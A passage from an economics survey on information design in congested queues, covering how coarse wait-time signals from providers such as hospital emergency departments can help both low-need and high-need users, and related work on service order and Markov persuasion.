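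In *Information Design for Congested Social Services*, Anunrojwong, Iyer and Manshadi (2020) show that this difficulty is general when all customers are alike. If customers who see the queue stop joining once it reaches length m, and the arrival rate is no higher than the service rate, the best signals improve on full information by at most a fraction 1/m. The provider can't easily mix good states with bad ones, because a queue can become long only by passing through every shorter length.

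Their main model adds a second group. Low-need users have an acceptable alternative, while high-need users have none and always join. The leading example is hospital emergency departments, some of which publish waiting times partly so that patients with less serious conditions can decide where and when to go. Some public housing authorities give applicants average waiting times, while others tell them nothing.

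High-need users lengthen the queue whatever the provider says, which makes "leave" credible to low-need users. If 40 percent of arrivals are high-need, with the total arrival rate still 1 and low-need users' payoffs unchanged, the provider now says "join" only when nobody is there. A low-need user who hears "leave" expects 1.67 people ahead of her and would lose 0.17 by joining, so she leaves.

| What users learn | Average payoff of low-need arrivals | Average time in the system for high-need users |
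|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2.50 |
| The exact length | 0.545 | 2.48 |
| Whether the queue is empty | 0.563 | 2.04 |

Both groups do better with the coarse signal than with exact information. Even a provider who could identify low-need users and turn them away couldn't improve on this outcome for both groups. Nobody is indifferent here, unlike the judge or the customers at the threshold of 3. Anunrojwong and colleagues say that in such cases the signals mainly coordinate users. With these payoffs, "leave" is credible when at least a third of arrivals are high-need. Once high-need users reach 60 percent of arrivals, the queue is so congested that low-need users stay away without any information.

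These results suggest that a hospital might do better to announce only whether the wait is above some level. It would then not have to estimate waits precisely, which is difficult in practice. Anunrojwong and colleagues argue that commitment is more plausible here because the provider wants what users would want before they arrive. They also consider people who watch several announcements before deciding. Those people learn more only when the queue is close to the threshold, so the policy would still turn away users at the busiest times. However, the model assumes that people know which group they belong to, and a patient with chest pain may not know how urgent her case is.

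### Leaving the line and other extensions

Lingenbrink and Iyer assume that customers who join stay until they are served. Che and Tercieux let customers leave at any time, and let the designer control entry, the order of service and information. Under a mild condition on service rates, the best system admits people up to a maximum queue length, serves them in order of arrival, and tells them only what to do. This holds for any weighting of customer welfare and profit. A designer who can refuse entry also doesn't have to make a "leave" recommendation credible.

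The order of service matters because people keep learning while they wait. In the example with a threshold of 3, a customer who has just joined expects to spend 2.5 units in the system. If she is still there after one unit, she may suspect the queue was longer than she hoped, but she has probably also moved forward. She stays because her expected remaining time falls to about 2.16 after one unit and about 1.91 after two.

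*Dynamic Market Design* (Che, 2026), a survey of this literature, uses a similar example to compare several service rules that all give the same average wait at the moment of joining. But if the server picks people at random or takes the latest arrival first, the expected remaining wait rises over time, and customers who were barely willing to join give up. Lingenbrink and Iyer's provider wants long queues because he maximizes revenue, although the survey describes him as maximizing consumer welfare.

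Work on related problems differs in whether receivers' choices affect the prior. In *Decentralized Signaling Mechanisms* (2025), an arriving customer has a fixed prior and chooses among several service locations, each of which sends signals based only on its own state. *Optimizing Throughput and Makespan of Queuing Systems by Information Design* (2023) studies public signals to drivers. Road conditions are drawn at random once, so the prior is fixed, but drivers still delay one another.

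*Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs* (2023) generalizes the feature that sets queues apart, which is that each receiver's action affects the next state. A long-lived sender advises a stream of receivers, who each act once. Receivers have only partial information about the past, so their beliefs depend on what earlier receivers did. In *Markov Persuasion Processes* (2024), actions also affect the next state, but each receiver knows the current state, and the sender's private information concerns a separate outcome. A queue would fit this second model if customers could see the line but not, for example, how difficult the next job was.
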